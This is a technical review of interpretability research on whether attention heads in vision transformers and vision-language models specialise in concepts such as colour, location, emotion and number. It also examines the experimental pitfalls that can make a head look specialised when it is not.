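TextSpan can describe CLIP's heads because CLIP represents images and phrases in the same space. Most vision transformers have no such space. DeiT is trained on ImageNet photographs and their class labels. DINO is trained on photographs alone, with one copy of the network learning to match, from a small crop, the output that a second copy produces from most of the picture. Neither model has a text encoder, so TextSpan has no phrase representations to compare with a head's output.

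Balasubramanian and colleagues dealt with this by mapping each head's output into CLIP's space. Besides DeiT and DINO, they studied DINOv2, which is trained on more images than DINO; Swin, which restricts attention to small windows; and MaxViT, which combines restricted attention with convolution, an older image-processing technique.

### Splitting up an unfamiliar architecture

The translation needs each head's direct contribution as its input. For CLIP, researchers derived the sum of these contributions by hand. Swin and MaxViT would each need a new derivation because they merge patches between stages, and some models average all the patches instead of using a class token.

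An algorithm called RepDecompose automates this step. As a model processes an image, the software records every operation in a computation graph. RepDecompose starts at the final vector and works backwards:

- At an addition, it splits the vector into the parts that the model added.
- At any other linear operation, such as multiplication by a fixed matrix, it applies the operation to each part separately.
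- At a nonlinear operation, it stops and records the part it has reached.

RepDecompose separates the heads within each attention stage and treats the scale in layer normalisation as a constant, as Gandelsman and colleagues did for CLIP.

For DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, Balasubramanian and colleagues treated the heads and MLPs in the last five blocks as separate components, which gives 60 heads and five MLPs. They kept 134 components for Swin and 156 for MaxViT, and combined everything earlier into one vector. Because the components include MLPs, their results are not always about heads.

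### One map per component

The second algorithm, CompAlign, learns a linear map for each component. If c_i is the contribution of component i, f_i is its map, and z is the vector that CLIP gives the same image, CompAlign minimises

L = E[1 − cos(Σ_i f_i(c_i), z)] + λ Σ_i ‖f_iᵀ f_i − I‖

Here E is the average over images, I is the identity matrix, and the double bars denote the size of a matrix. The first term is small when the translated contributions add up to a vector that points the same way as CLIP's. The second is small when each map is close to a rotation or reflection. The maps can be trained on unlabelled images.

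The second term is needed because an unrestricted map could change what a component appears to do. Suppose a head's output varies by 3 units along a shape direction and by 1 unit along a texture direction. A map that stretched the texture direction fivefold would increase its variation to 5 units, and TextSpan would label the head a texture head. A rotation would keep the variations at 3 and 1.

Balasubramanian and colleagues derive the constraint from two requirements. If one vector is not longer than another before translation, it must not be longer afterwards, first when the same map translates both vectors and second when different maps do. Two vectors of equal length must therefore still be equal in length after translation, since neither may be longer than the other. So each map multiplies every length by the same factor, and the second requirement makes that factor the same for all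 components. Each map must then be a rotation or reflection combined with that common scaling. Cosine similarity ignores overall length, so the factor can be set to 1.

A map that preserves lengths can still give a head the wrong name. For example, it could rotate the head's shape direction onto CLIP's texture direction and satisfy the constraint. Only the first term discourages such errors, and it applies to the sum of the components rather than to each one.

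### How good the translation is

DeiT allows a check of individual components because its last step compares the image vector with a learned vector for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and these class vectors can be used in place of phrases. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan with the class vectors and treated the ten class names it chose for each component as the correct description. They then translated the components into CLIP's space, ran TextSpan with CLIP's text vectors for the same class names, and counted exact matches.

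| Method | Match rate | Cosine distance from CLIP's image vector |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| One map each, no rotation constraint | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| CompAlign | 0.185 | 0.17 |

A match rate of 0.185 means that fewer than two of the ten names are right. Two random lists of ten classes would match at a rate of about 0.01, so the translation still carries information about the components. Most of the improvement over a single map comes from using separate maps, and the rotation constraint adds only 0.03.

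Exact matching is a harsh standard because it gives no credit for near misses. For one component, which the paper describes as random, DeiT's own class vectors gave wardrobe, medicine cabinet, window shade, desk, barbershop, refrigerator, library, shoji screen, bathtub and dining table. CompAlign found the last three, and its "filing cabinet" and "bookstore" were close to others on the list. It also returned snorkel, red wolf, Norwich terrier and gyromitra (a mushroom), which are unrelated to the list.

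The original list is clearly about furniture and rooms, so a component of a model trained without captions can have a coherent description in the model's own terms, without help from CLIP. Anyone who saw only the translated list would probably have called the component mixed, so the translation can hide a real theme.

DeiT's class vectors represent only objects, animals and a few kinds of place, so they can't reveal a head that specialises in colour. They also can't be used to check DINO or DINOv2, which are trained without class labels.

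### Scoring components for a feature

Balasubramanian and colleagues score every component for every feature, rather than giving each component a label. They describe each feature, such as colour, with a short list of phrases. The list for colour has six, from "blue color" to "white color". The list for location has sea, beach, forest, desert, city, sky and marsh, so it covers scene type rather than geolocation. They say they chose the phrases arbitrarily.

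The method converts the phrase vectors into perpendicular directions b_1 to b_K. The score of component i is then

score(i) = (1/K) Σ_k corr(f_i(c_i)·b_k, Z·b_k)

where Z is the sum of all the translated contributions and corr is the correlation across images. A component scores high if its output along these directions rises and falls with the whole model's.

Correlation ignores the size of a head's contribution. Suppose the whole model's values along one direction are 8, 2, 6 and 4 on four photographs. A head that contributes 4, 1, 3 and 2 has a correlation of 1 with these values, and so does a head that contributes 0.04, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02, although removing the second head would change almost nothing. A head that responds to grass could also score well for green. The score is useful for shortlisting components, but a high score doesn't show that a component is specialised.

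To validate the scores, Balasubramanian and colleagues computed a second set by correlating each component's cosine similarity to a phrase with that of CLIP's own image vector. They then compared the rankings from the two sets using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Model | Training | Agreement when ranking components for a feature | Agreement when ranking features for a component |
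|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | class labels | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DINO | images only | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Swin | class labels | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| MaxViT | class labels | 0.85 | 0.68 |

This test is weaker than it seems because CompAlign trains the maps so that Z points the same way as CLIP's image vector. Both scores therefore compare a component with nearly the same thing, which guarantees some agreement. Neither score uses photographs that people have labelled for colour or texture. The last column is more relevant to labelling a head because it concerns which feature a component represents best, and for DeiT the two scores agree only moderately on that.

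Agreement also depends on the feature. It was between 0.82 and 0.91 for location in all five models, but only 0.51 for shape in DINOv2.

### Many components for each feature, and many features for each component

The main finding is that one component may carry several features, and one feature is usually spread over several components. Balasubramanian and colleagues ranked DeiT's components by relevance to location, then searched for "forest" and "beach" using three components at a time. A large fraction of these groups retrieved suitable pictures.

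They report that single components in Swin and MaxViT don't respond strongly to any feature, but encode features well in combination. The paper gives few numbers for this. In the clearest comparison, they retrieved pictures that shared one feature with a reference picture, which took about nine components added together in Swin and MaxViT and about three in the other models. They tuned this number for each picture. Swin and MaxViT have more than twice as many components as the others, so nine is about 6 or 7 per cent of their total, compared with nearly 5 per cent for DeiT. Much of the difference could arise because Swin and MaxViT divide similar work among more components.

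The retrieval experiment is also the best evidence for some specialisation in these models. For each feature, Balasubramanian and colleagues chose the components with the largest gap between their score for that feature and their highest score for any other, which is a test of selectivity. They then compared pictures using the chosen components' untranslated outputs. For a handbag with a leopard print, the pattern components retrieved leopards, and the fabric components retrieved bags made of similar glossy material. CLIP helped to choose the components, but it could not have created the difference in what they retrieved. However, the examples are hand-picked and show small groups of components, not single heads.

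Balasubramanian and colleagues got causal evidence by removing each model's ten location components. The table shows the results on Waterbirds by bird and background.

| Model | Waterbird on land (%) | Landbird on water (%) | Waterbird on water (%) | Landbird on land (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 78.7 → 88.6 | 98.5 → 97.1 | 99.1 → 98.0 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 83.2 → 94.3 | 98.5 → 94.4 | 98.2 → 95.6 |
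| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 98.1 | 97.1 → 97.8 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 100.0 → 99.7 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 89.3 → 92.3 | 98.9 → 98.9 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| MaxViT | 79.6 → 81.4 | 77.7 → 83.2 | 95.9 → 94.2 | 97.0 → 96.1 |

In all five models, accuracy rose where the background was misleading and stayed level or fell slightly where it was helpful. As with CLIP, this suggests that the removed components carried information about the background. DINO gained most, while DINOv2 already made few mistakes. The paper does not report a control in which random components are removed, which is a serious gap because random removal helped CLIP considerably on the same task. Ten components make up 15 per cent of those considered in DeiT and DINO, so the result concerns a sizeable group.

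Some of these models may be more redundant than CLIP. Balasubramanian and colleagues mean-ablated layers one by one, starting from the last. In DINOv2, as in CLIP, accuracy on ImageNet quickly fell to zero. In the four models trained on ImageNet, it reached zero only after they had ablated more than half the layers. They conclude that these models store useful features in several layers. That would make it harder to detect a single head's role by ablating it.

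### Heads that specialise in where they look

Attention maps need no text encoder, so many studies of text-free models use them to examine where heads attend. A head that always attends to objects need not encode any one concept, although such results can be mistaken for discoveries of concept heads. Attention maps could also miss a colour head, because a head that gathers colour evenly from the whole picture would show no pattern in its map.

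The simplest case is a head with a purely positional role. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2023) compares vision transformers trained in different ways and reports that, across the training methods, some heads attend to a token right next to the current one. This role is easy to describe, but it is unrelated to what the picture shows.

DINO's heads also attend to different parts of a scene. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, trained 36 small vision transformers, half with DINO and half with class labels. They showed the models video clips, treated the point where the class token's attention peaked in each head as that head's "gaze", and compared it with eye-tracking data from people. In the DINO models, heads in the later layers fell into three groups. About 20 per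 cent attended to key points such as a character's eyes, 60 per cent to whole figures, and 20 per cent to the background. Attention was more scattered in the models trained with labels.

The University of Osaka's *Self-trained vision transformers mimic human gaze with surprising precision*, a summary of the study, reports 144 grouped heads. A single 12-layer model of this size has 72, so the groups must combine heads from several trained models. This makes it less likely that the groups are a quirk of one training run. But many of the clips show people, and a head that follows eyes in a film might follow any small, high-contrast detail in other pictures.

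In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) compared patches by their queries, keys and values. They found that information about objects was spread across DINO's layers, and that the class token's attention in the final layer often included irrelevant areas. Their method therefore searches the whole network for object-centred heads.

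### Separating content from position

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) examines why a head attends to one patch rather than another. It uses 5,000 ImageNet images to compare DINOv2 with a vision transformer trained on labels. Both models have 12 layers of 12 heads.

The method first splits every token into three parts:

token = overall average + position part + content part

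For example, the position part for the top-left patch is the average of the top-left token over all images, minus the average token over all images and positions. The content part is what remains, so it depends on the particular image.

The second step applies SVD to the matrix that produces a head's attention scores. This gives 64 pairs of directions per head, which the paper calls modes. In each mode, the score is high when one token's query points along the first direction and another token's key points along the second. A mode can match content with content (such as an eye with a head), position with position (such as the left side with the right), or content with position.

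In both models, interactions involving content accounted for most of the attention scores' strength. DINOv2 relied more than the label-trained model on combinations of content and position, and spread its interactions over more modes. It also kept a usable map of the image grid throughout the network, whereas the positions in the label-trained model had collapsed almost onto a line by layer 5.

The paper reports that both heads and single modes specialise as content, position or mixed operators, but its evidence is better for modes. When each model's 9,216 modes are plotted by their shares of the different interactions, they cluster near the corners of a triangle instead of spreading across it. According to the appendix, fine-grained specialisation appears in modes rather than in whole heads. This fits the finding that directions within CLIP's heads can be purer than the heads themselves.

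The result for heads is also hard to reconstruct from the method. The appendix describes scaling the modes' strengths so that they add up to 1 within each head for every type of interaction. Adding up these scaled values would give every head the same profile, so the comparison of heads must use another calculation, which the paper doesn't specify.

"Content" is also a broad category. A head that matches patches by colour and one that matches them by animal part would both count as content heads. The analysis covers only queries and keys, so it can't show what either head copies.

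### Objects and background

*Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* scores a narrower kind of spatial role. For each head and image, let A be the probability that a random object patch receives more attention than a random background patch. The head's score is

s = max(A, 1 − A)

so a head can score well by favouring either side. The average over images, layers and heads is the model's index.

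Training with text is evidently not necessary for heads to separate objects from background. In a comparison of 16 publicly available models, two full-attention models that learned without text, DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, had average indices of 0.626 and 0.642. SigLIP2, which learned from image-text pairs, scored 0.638. The 11 models with full attention averaged 0.631, and all of them scored higher than the five that mostly confine attention to separate windows, which averaged 0.585.

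These values are closer to 0.5, which means no separation, than to 1. Taking the maximum for each image also raises them. A head with A = 0.6 on half the images and 0.4 on the other half would score 0.6, even though it has no consistent preference. But the paper shows heads that keep the same preference from image to image, so taking the maximum probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

To find the cause of the gap, the researchers trained encoders that differed only in their attention, each together with a small language model. Replacing separate windows with overlapping ones raised the index from 0.577 to 0.588. Ordering the patches row by row, so that neighbours in the sequence were usually neighbours in the image, raised it to 0.600, close to the 0.606 reached with full attention.

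Across eight such designs, those with a higher index tended to answer questions about images better (a correlation of 0.86). The researchers trained each design only once, and the correlation fell to 0.66 later in training. The design with the highest index, 0.611, did worse on image tasks than ordinary full attention, so more separation doesn't always improve performance.

Mean-ablating the eight heads with the highest values lowered the average score on 23 tasks by 1.25 points, surprisingly close to the 1.07-point drop from mean-ablating the eight with the lowest. The paper concludes that individual heads are interchangeable and that specialisation is a collective property. But it describes ranking the heads by A, not by s. If it did rank them this way, the eight lowest heads are those that most favour the background, and the experiment compares two kinds of specialist rather than specialists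 with unspecialised heads.

Removing all 16 heads lowered scores by 16.7 points on a text-reading test and 13.1 points on a visual search test. Without a control that removes 16 other heads, we can't tell whether the drop comes from losing these specialised heads or from losing more heads.

### Training heads to look at different places

Spatial specialisation can also be a training goal. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) added two terms to DINOv2's training. For each image, they chose a random box and found the five of the last layer's 16 heads that attended most strongly to it. They switched off the other 11 and multiplied the outputs of the chosen five by 16/5 to compensate.

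The first term, the inside-focus loss, trains the model so that its output for the whole image, computed using only those five heads, matches its teacher copy's output for the contents of the box alone. The outside-focus loss instead selects heads that attend outside the box and gives the teacher the image with the box masked, and neither loss needs labels.

The table compares ViT-L models trained from scratch on ImageNet. Entropy measures how widely attention spreads, with 1 for perfectly even attention.

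| Measure | DINOv2 training | With both added terms |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of single heads | 0.884 | 0.749 |
| Entropy of the heads' averaged attention | 0.927 | 0.917 |
| Overlap with true object outlines (%) | 63.67 | 67.29 |
| Classification by nearest neighbours (%) | 81.7 | 80.3 |
| Classification with a trained linear layer (%) | 82.6 | 81.8 |

Each head attended to a smaller area, but together the heads still covered nearly as much of the image. Averaged over many images, the original heads mostly attended to the centre, and the new ones attended to different regions. Object outlines improved but classification got slightly worse, perhaps because ImageNet photographs usually have one main object in the middle. Training also took almost twice as long. The added terms don't let researchers choose where each head attends, so they still have to find this out after training.

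Nozawa and colleagues distinguish this spatial specialisation from the content-based kind, which they say DINOv2 already has and their model retains. They base this claim on attention maps and did not test what the heads output. Tying a head to a region could make its output less selective. A head that attends mostly to the upper left might copy sky from one photograph, a bird from the next and a shop sign from a third, and its phrases would look as muddled as those for L20.H9 in CLIP. Scoring both models' heads on photographs labelled for colour, texture and scene type would show whether sharper attention makes the heads' output less selective.

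## Do models that describe images in words have heads for colour, sentiment and number?

CLIP can score captions but not write them, whereas models such as LLaVA can describe pictures and answer questions about them because they join an image encoder to a language model. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. The encoder turns the picture's patches into a sequence of vectors, and a small adapter projects each vector into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model processes these projected vectors together with the words of the prompt and writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is now a word or part of a word.

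The heads in this section are in the language model, which processes visual information after an encoder has extracted it. Findings about them are therefore related evidence and can't establish that any head in a vision transformer is specialised. They are also only loosely connected to the CLIP results, because LLaVA's language model receives the patch vectors, whereas TextSpan's lists describe what CLIP's heads write to the class token.

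### Starting from a concept

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) starts with a concept and searches for heads that fit it, the reverse of TextSpan, which searches for phrases that fit a given head.

Heads in models that describe images in words can be interpreted without CLIP's text encoder, because the language model already links vectors to words. Its last step multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A larger dot product with the row for "pink" makes the model more likely to write "pink" next, so a head that adds a vector in the direction of that row directly promotes the word.

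To rank heads for colour, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on many images and record each head's output, averaged over the image patches.
2. Keep only the rows of the unembedding matrix that belong to a list of colour words.
3. Approximate each head's outputs with those rows, using SOMP, the close relative of TextSpan, typically for 50 rounds.
4. Rank the heads by the share of their variance that the colour words explain.

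If colour words explain 60 per cent of one head's variance and 10 per cent of another's, the first ranks higher. Someone who wants to control colour words needs only this one ranking, instead of reading a thousand lists of phrases. But every concept gets a top 16 heads, even if no head specialises in it, so the ranking alone isn't evidence of specialisation. A head could also rank high for both colour and fruit. The published algorithm doesn't subtract a head's average output before the search, so unless the researchers did this beforehand, a head that promoted "red" for every picture could rank high too.

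With the full vocabulary, the same algorithm produces lists like TextSpan's. In Mistral-7B, a language model that handles only text, the top tokens for L25.H14 are December, July, April, October and February, and those for L30.H28 are 9, 1, 3, 7 and "five". (Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, a thesis that includes this work, specifies that layers and heads count from 0.)

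### Removing and adding words in captions

Basile and colleagues tested the rankings on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, whose language model is a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned to work with images. They multiplied the outputs of the top-ranked heads by −1 to suppress a concept, or by 5 to amplify it, and had the model write one-sentence captions for photographs from the Flickr30k dataset. They counted the words in the captions that belonged to the concept, and measured caption quality with CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with captions that people wrote.

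As a control, they repeated each test on ten random sets of other heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the original set. The table gives all results as percentages of the unedited model's, using the median for the random sets.

| Concept | Words, 16 heads inverted | Words, 16 random heads inverted | CIDEr, 16 heads inverted | Words, 32 heads amplified | Words, 32 random heads amplified | CIDEr, 32 heads amplified |
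|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 18 | 115 | 91 | 244 | 96 | 89 |
| Sentiment | 10 | 132 | 98 | 457 | 102 | 88 |
| Quantity | 10 | 103 | 83 | 161 | 93 | 90 |

Inverting 16 heads, about 1.6 per cent of the total, removed most of the concept's words and kept caption quality above 80 per cent. Amplifying 32 heads raised the count of those words by at least 61 per cent. Doing the same to matched random heads had neither effect, so the ranking identifies heads that influence these words.

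The unedited captions probably contained only about 30 sentiment words in total, since every published ratio for the chosen heads is a whole multiple of one-thirtieth. The drop to 10 per cent would then be from 30 words to three, which is still a large effect compared with the random sets.

CIDEr is a limited check on what else changed. Inverting the colour heads removed only the word "pink" from "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater". Inverting the quantity heads changed "Two men holding a large check" to "Man holding a check", which also lost "large". Amplifying the same heads changed "two women walking dogs" to a caption about three people walking two dogs. Basile and colleagues didn't measure whether the added colours and numbers were correct, or how inverting the colour heads affected sentiment and quantity words. Counting all three kinds of words after each intervention would be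 a simple test of selectivity.

A test of selectivity on text used Mistral-7B and a set of trivia questions. Inverting eight or more of the heads ranked highest for country names noticeably lowered scores on questions whose answer is a country. Scores on other questions fell more gradually.

The caption results were similar in LLaVA-NeXT-13B but weaker in two models from other families. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, inverting eight heads cut colour words to 14 per cent, but inverting 16 cut them only to 42 per cent. In Gemma3-12B, inverting 32 colour heads left colour words at 106 per cent, while inverting 32 random heads cut them to 27 per cent. Inverting the random heads also mostly ruined the captions, with CIDEr at 25 per cent, so a low count of colour words is meaningful only if the captions remain good.

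### What inverting a head tests

Inversion is a stronger intervention than the ablations used on CLIP. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of "pink" and the rest of the model adds 2. Setting the head to zero leaves a score of 2, and the model may still write "pink". Inverting the head changes its 3 to −3, which lowers the score to −1. The word can therefore disappear even if the model had enough information to produce it without that head. These experiments show that the heads can control the words, but not how much the model normally depends on those heads.

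Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, show that redirecting heads' attention and blocking it can give different results. They studied heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attend to the part of a picture relevant to a question. Forcing sets of these heads to attend to a chosen region shifted the answers no more than doing the same to matched random sets. Blocking the heads from attending to the image had a far larger effect for some sets than for any of 250 random ones. Mean-ablating the colour heads in LLaVA would show whether its captions depend on them.

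### Digits, road signs and textures

Basile and colleagues also had LLaVA classify pictures from six datasets by writing the class name. This time they ranked heads by the class names. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's.

| Dataset | 16 heads inverted | 16 random heads inverted | 32 heads inverted | 32 random heads inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 28 | 100 | 12 | 99 |
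| SVHN (house numbers) | 25 | 100 | 17 | 102 |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 1 | 93 | 3 | 88 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 64 | 88 | 42 | 74 |
| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 82 | 100 | 46 | 93 |
| DTD (textures) | 94 | 99 | 58 | 96 |

The two datasets of digits shared many of their top 16 heads, as did the two datasets of images taken from above. Inverting the heads chosen for either digit dataset also greatly reduced accuracy on road signs. Basile and colleagues suggest that some heads help to recognise numbers in general, since all three datasets contain numbers.

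Some of the overlap between the digit datasets follows from the method. Both have the digits as their classes, so the ranking used essentially the same words for both. The overlap does show that handwriting and house numbers make the same heads write along the directions for those words. But the fall in accuracy is ambiguous, because a model that still recognised a 7 but could no longer output "7" would also be marked wrong.

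Textures were the exception, as inverting 16 heads barely affected accuracy. Basile and colleagues take this as a hint that more heads carry redundant information for this task. Inverting 32 heads lowered accuracy to 58 per cent, which fits that explanation but would also fit a ranking that put some of the important heads below sixteenth place. The result seems specific to this model, since inverting 16 heads cut texture accuracy to 76 per cent in LLaVA-NeXT-13B and to 23 per cent in Gemma3-12B.

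### Heads for emotion

Emotion can affect the tone of a whole paragraph without being named, so sentiment words in captions are only a small part of how a model handles it. In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore measured emotion using a direction in the residual stream. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B, whose language model has 36 layers, numbered from 0.

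Zhang and colleagues collected pictures that clearly showed happiness, sadness, anger or fear, and used an image generator to make a neutral copy of each. They gave the model one of the two versions with a neutral sentence, such as one about finding a piece of paper in a pocket, and asked it to continue the text with emotion. For each emotion, they took the average difference between the model's internal states for the two versions as a direction. They used 250 pairs to find the directions and another 250 to analyse the model.

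To score a head, they ran the model on the neutral picture but gave that head the output it had produced for the emotional one. They then measured how far this moved a later layer towards the emotion's direction:

score = (patched − neutral) / (emotional − neutral)

Each term is the cosine similarity between the later layer's attention output and the emotion's direction. A score of 1 means the head alone restores the whole difference, and 0 means it restores none of it.

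Which heads mattered depended on the later layer. For layer 19, few heads were important for all four emotions, though some groups of heads were important for sadness, anger and fear but not happiness. For layer 35, the last one, many heads were important for all four. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers emotional cues through specialised heads in layers 8 to 18, then expresses them through general heads in layers 19 to 35.

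Even the earlier heads may not specialise in a single emotion. A head shared by sadness, anger and fear could respond to anything unpleasant. It could also respond to objects, because the instructions for making the neutral copies were to remove tears, party hats and threatening weapons as well as change faces. A head that detected knives would therefore score well for anger or fear.

Zhang and colleagues disabled the anger heads in runs with angry pictures, which greatly weakened the emotion in the text. Restoring the heads' outputs in runs with neutral pictures brought the emotion back. Doing the same with an equal number of random heads changed little. This is good evidence that the heads matter for anger. However, the test combined the earlier and later heads, so it doesn't confirm their separate roles. It also doesn't show whether the anger heads matter for happiness too.

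Random heads did better in a second experiment. Zhang and colleagues doubled the attention scores for the image in the top ten heads for each emotion, then tested the model on three emotion benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Unedited | Chosen heads | Random heads | Random gain as a share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MER2023 | 53.9 | 59.1 | 56.4 | 47% |
| CMU-MOSI | 51.7 | 55.9 | 53.8 | 50% |
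| OV-MERD+ | 40.4 | 47.4 | 41.9 | 22% |

On two of the three, randomly chosen heads gave about half the gain. Attending more to the picture probably helps no matter which heads do it, so only the rest of the gain is evidence for emotion heads.

### Seeing a colour or writing its name

A head that promotes colour words might encode the colour of the sweater, or it might only make the model more likely to use adjectives like "pink". The caption experiments can't distinguish these roles, because inverting either kind of head would remove the colour words.

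Wording may play a large part. Head Pursuit selects heads by the words they promote, and Mistral-7B, a text-only model, has a head for number words. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that changing only the size of the language model changed which colour names the combined model used. Nikankin and colleagues gave three models the same tasks in image and text form, including counting, naming an object's colour and judging sentiment, and compared the components used for each form. The components that produced the answer were interchangeable between the two forms, but those that processed the image or the text were not.

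LLaVA's colour heads probably do more than control wording. Basile and colleagues ranked the heads by their outputs at the positions of the image patches. The picture comes before the instruction in the prompt, and each position can attend only to earlier ones, so any variation in those outputs must come from the picture. The variation might still reflect the objects shown rather than their colours, if the model has learned from text that bananas, for example, are yellow. Pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as blue bananas, would test this. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a dataset of this kind to study heads that favour the prompt over the picture.

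For number, there is some evidence that different heads do the two jobs. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes some heads that transfer information from the image into the part of the model that handles the counting question, and others that promote the final number while paying little attention to the image. The quantity heads in LLaVA could be of either kind.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, distinguished heads that affect which shape a model names from heads that affect the language of its answer. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B questions such as "What shape is the green marker?" in four languages. They then took 32 heads that read the relevant part of the image and copied their outputs from a run with one picture and language into a run with another. In 82 per cent of cases, the model named the shape from the first picture in the language of the second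 question. Copying the outputs of a different set of 16 heads changed the language in 95.3 per cent of cases and never changed the shape. Copying from random heads had neither effect.

The same design would work for colour, with the colour itself as the answer. Take one run with a red shape and an English question, and another with a blue shape and a French question, then copy the colour heads' outputs from the first run into the second. The possible answers have different meanings:

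| Answer | What the copied heads carry |
|---|---|
| rouge | the colour, independently of the language |
| red | the colour together with its English name |
| blue | the language only |
| bleu | neither |

Questions that can be answered without naming a colour would test perception more directly. One could invert the colour heads and ask the model whether two cars are the same colour, and whether they are the same shape. If the heads carry colour information, accuracy should fall on the first question and stay the same on the second. If they only control wording, the model should answer both correctly but still leave colours out of its captions.

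Basile and colleagues suggest a related experiment for future work: disabling heads only at the image-patch positions. For colour, this would be compared with disabling the same heads only where the model generates the caption. If colour words disappeared only in the second case, the heads would affect captions through word choice, regardless of any information they added at the patches.

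## How can a head seem specialised when it is not?

A head can get a misleading label at any stage, from the first run of TextSpan to the choice of heads for a published table. Most of the checks need little extra compute because they reuse head outputs the researcher has already recorded.

### A list for every head

TextSpan cannot show that a head has no role. Each round adds the phrase with the largest variance, however small. Suppose a head's output were pure noise, spread evenly over its 64 dimensions. Every direction would explain 1/64 (1.6 per cent) of the variance, so the algorithm would pick whichever phrase had the longest vector after projection into the head's space. It would still return five phrases, and the list would probably look much like the one for L20.H9.

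The labelling step can then name such a list. For example, ChatGPT labelled head L21.H6 "Professions" in the study by Madasu and colleagues.

A stopping rule would help. The researcher could randomly rotate the head's outputs, which breaks their connection with the phrases, and measure how much variance the best phrase still explains. The list of phrases for the original outputs would end when the next phrase explained no more than that. Some heads would get two phrases, and some would get none.

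### Phrases missing from the pool

If the pool has no phrase for a head's concept, TextSpan returns the nearest phrases it has. Gentile and colleagues point out that TextSpan's original pool leaves out unsafe content, although they found directions for nudity and violence in CLIP's heads. For a head that responded to violence, TextSpan might therefore return phrases about red, crowds and sport, and a reader might think the head is mixed, or even that it specialises in colour.

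The extra phrases about colours and letters create the opposite bias, towards finding heads for those concepts. Repeating the analysis with a pool of phrases chosen independently of the label can check for this bias.

A larger pool also produces closer matches by chance, so it isn't automatically a better test. If the phrases were random directions in a head's 64-dimensional space, the closest of 3,498 phrases to an arbitrary direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.42. With the 1.35 million concepts of ConceptNet, it would be about 0.56. Gentile and colleagues found that ConceptNet reconstructed CLIP's directions better than three smaller pools did, but some of that advantage must come from size alone. Drawing 3,498 concepts at random from ConceptNet would give a fairer comparison with the original pool.

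### Images that favour one concept

A short formula shows how strongly TextSpan's ranking depends on the images. If a head adds an amount a along some direction whenever a concept is present, and the concept appears in a share p of the images, the resulting variance is

p(1 − p)a²

About 12 per cent of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so if a head's output differs by a between pictures with and without dogs, that difference produces a variance of 0.106a². In a collection where 1 per cent of the pictures showed dogs, the same difference would produce a variance of 0.0099a², less than a tenth as much. This may be one reason why "An image with dogs" appears in the lists for six heads.

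Rare concepts have the reverse problem, which may be why TextSpan's list for L23.H11 missed most of the letters in that head's weights. A better pool of phrases would not have helped, because the pool already had plenty about letters.

Small changes in procedure can also alter the phrases TextSpan lists for a head. For L21.H6, Madasu and colleagues list the same first four phrases as Gandelsman and colleagues, but the fifth is "A leg" in one paper and "Serene countryside sunrise" in the other. A label shouldn't be trusted if it depends on a single phrase that varies like this. Running TextSpan on a second set of images, with a different mix of subjects, shows which phrases still appear.

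### Variation outside the list

Principal component analysis puts a rough limit on how much of a head's output five phrases can describe. In late layers, a head's first component explains about 10 per cent of its variance on average. No later component can explain more than the first, so the top five together explain at most about 50 per cent on average. Five phrases can't explain more than the top five components, so the published list for a typical late head leaves at least about half of its variation unexplained.

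The actual share could be much lower. Five random directions in a 64-dimensional space would explain about 8 per cent of the variance (5/64). If a paper reported the share explained by each head's phrases alongside the shares for five random directions and the five best components, readers could see whether "colour head" describes most of the head or only a small part. For example, if the phrases explained 12 per cent and the five best components explained 45 per cent, the label would omit most of what five directions could have captured.

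### Reading a theme into L20.H9

TextSpan's list for L20.H9 contains an Asian temple, city nightlife, the letter R, mosaic artwork and the Rub' al Khali desert. Someone looking for a head that specialises in places could count three of the five: the temple, the city and the desert. If they also assumed that the mosaic was on a mosque wall and the letter was on a street sign, all five would seem to fit.

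The label "patterns" fits all five just as well. A mosaic is a pattern, temples have carved and tiled roofs, a city at night is a grid of lights, and wind leaves ripples in sand. The letter R is a high-contrast arrangement of strokes. A language model asked to justify either label could do so fluently.

The two labels make different predictions about photographs, so an experiment can separate them.

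| Photographs to compare | Output if the head encodes places | Output if the head encodes patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rippled and smooth sand in the same desert | similar | different |
| Close-ups of a mosaic and of a plain tile | similar | different |
| A smooth dune and a blank wall on a city street | different | similar |

Similar outputs from L20.H9 for the dune and the wall would count heavily against "places", and similar outputs for the mosaic and the plain tile would count against "patterns". The head might also respond to all of these differences, which would make it mixed, or to none of them, which would make both labels wrong.

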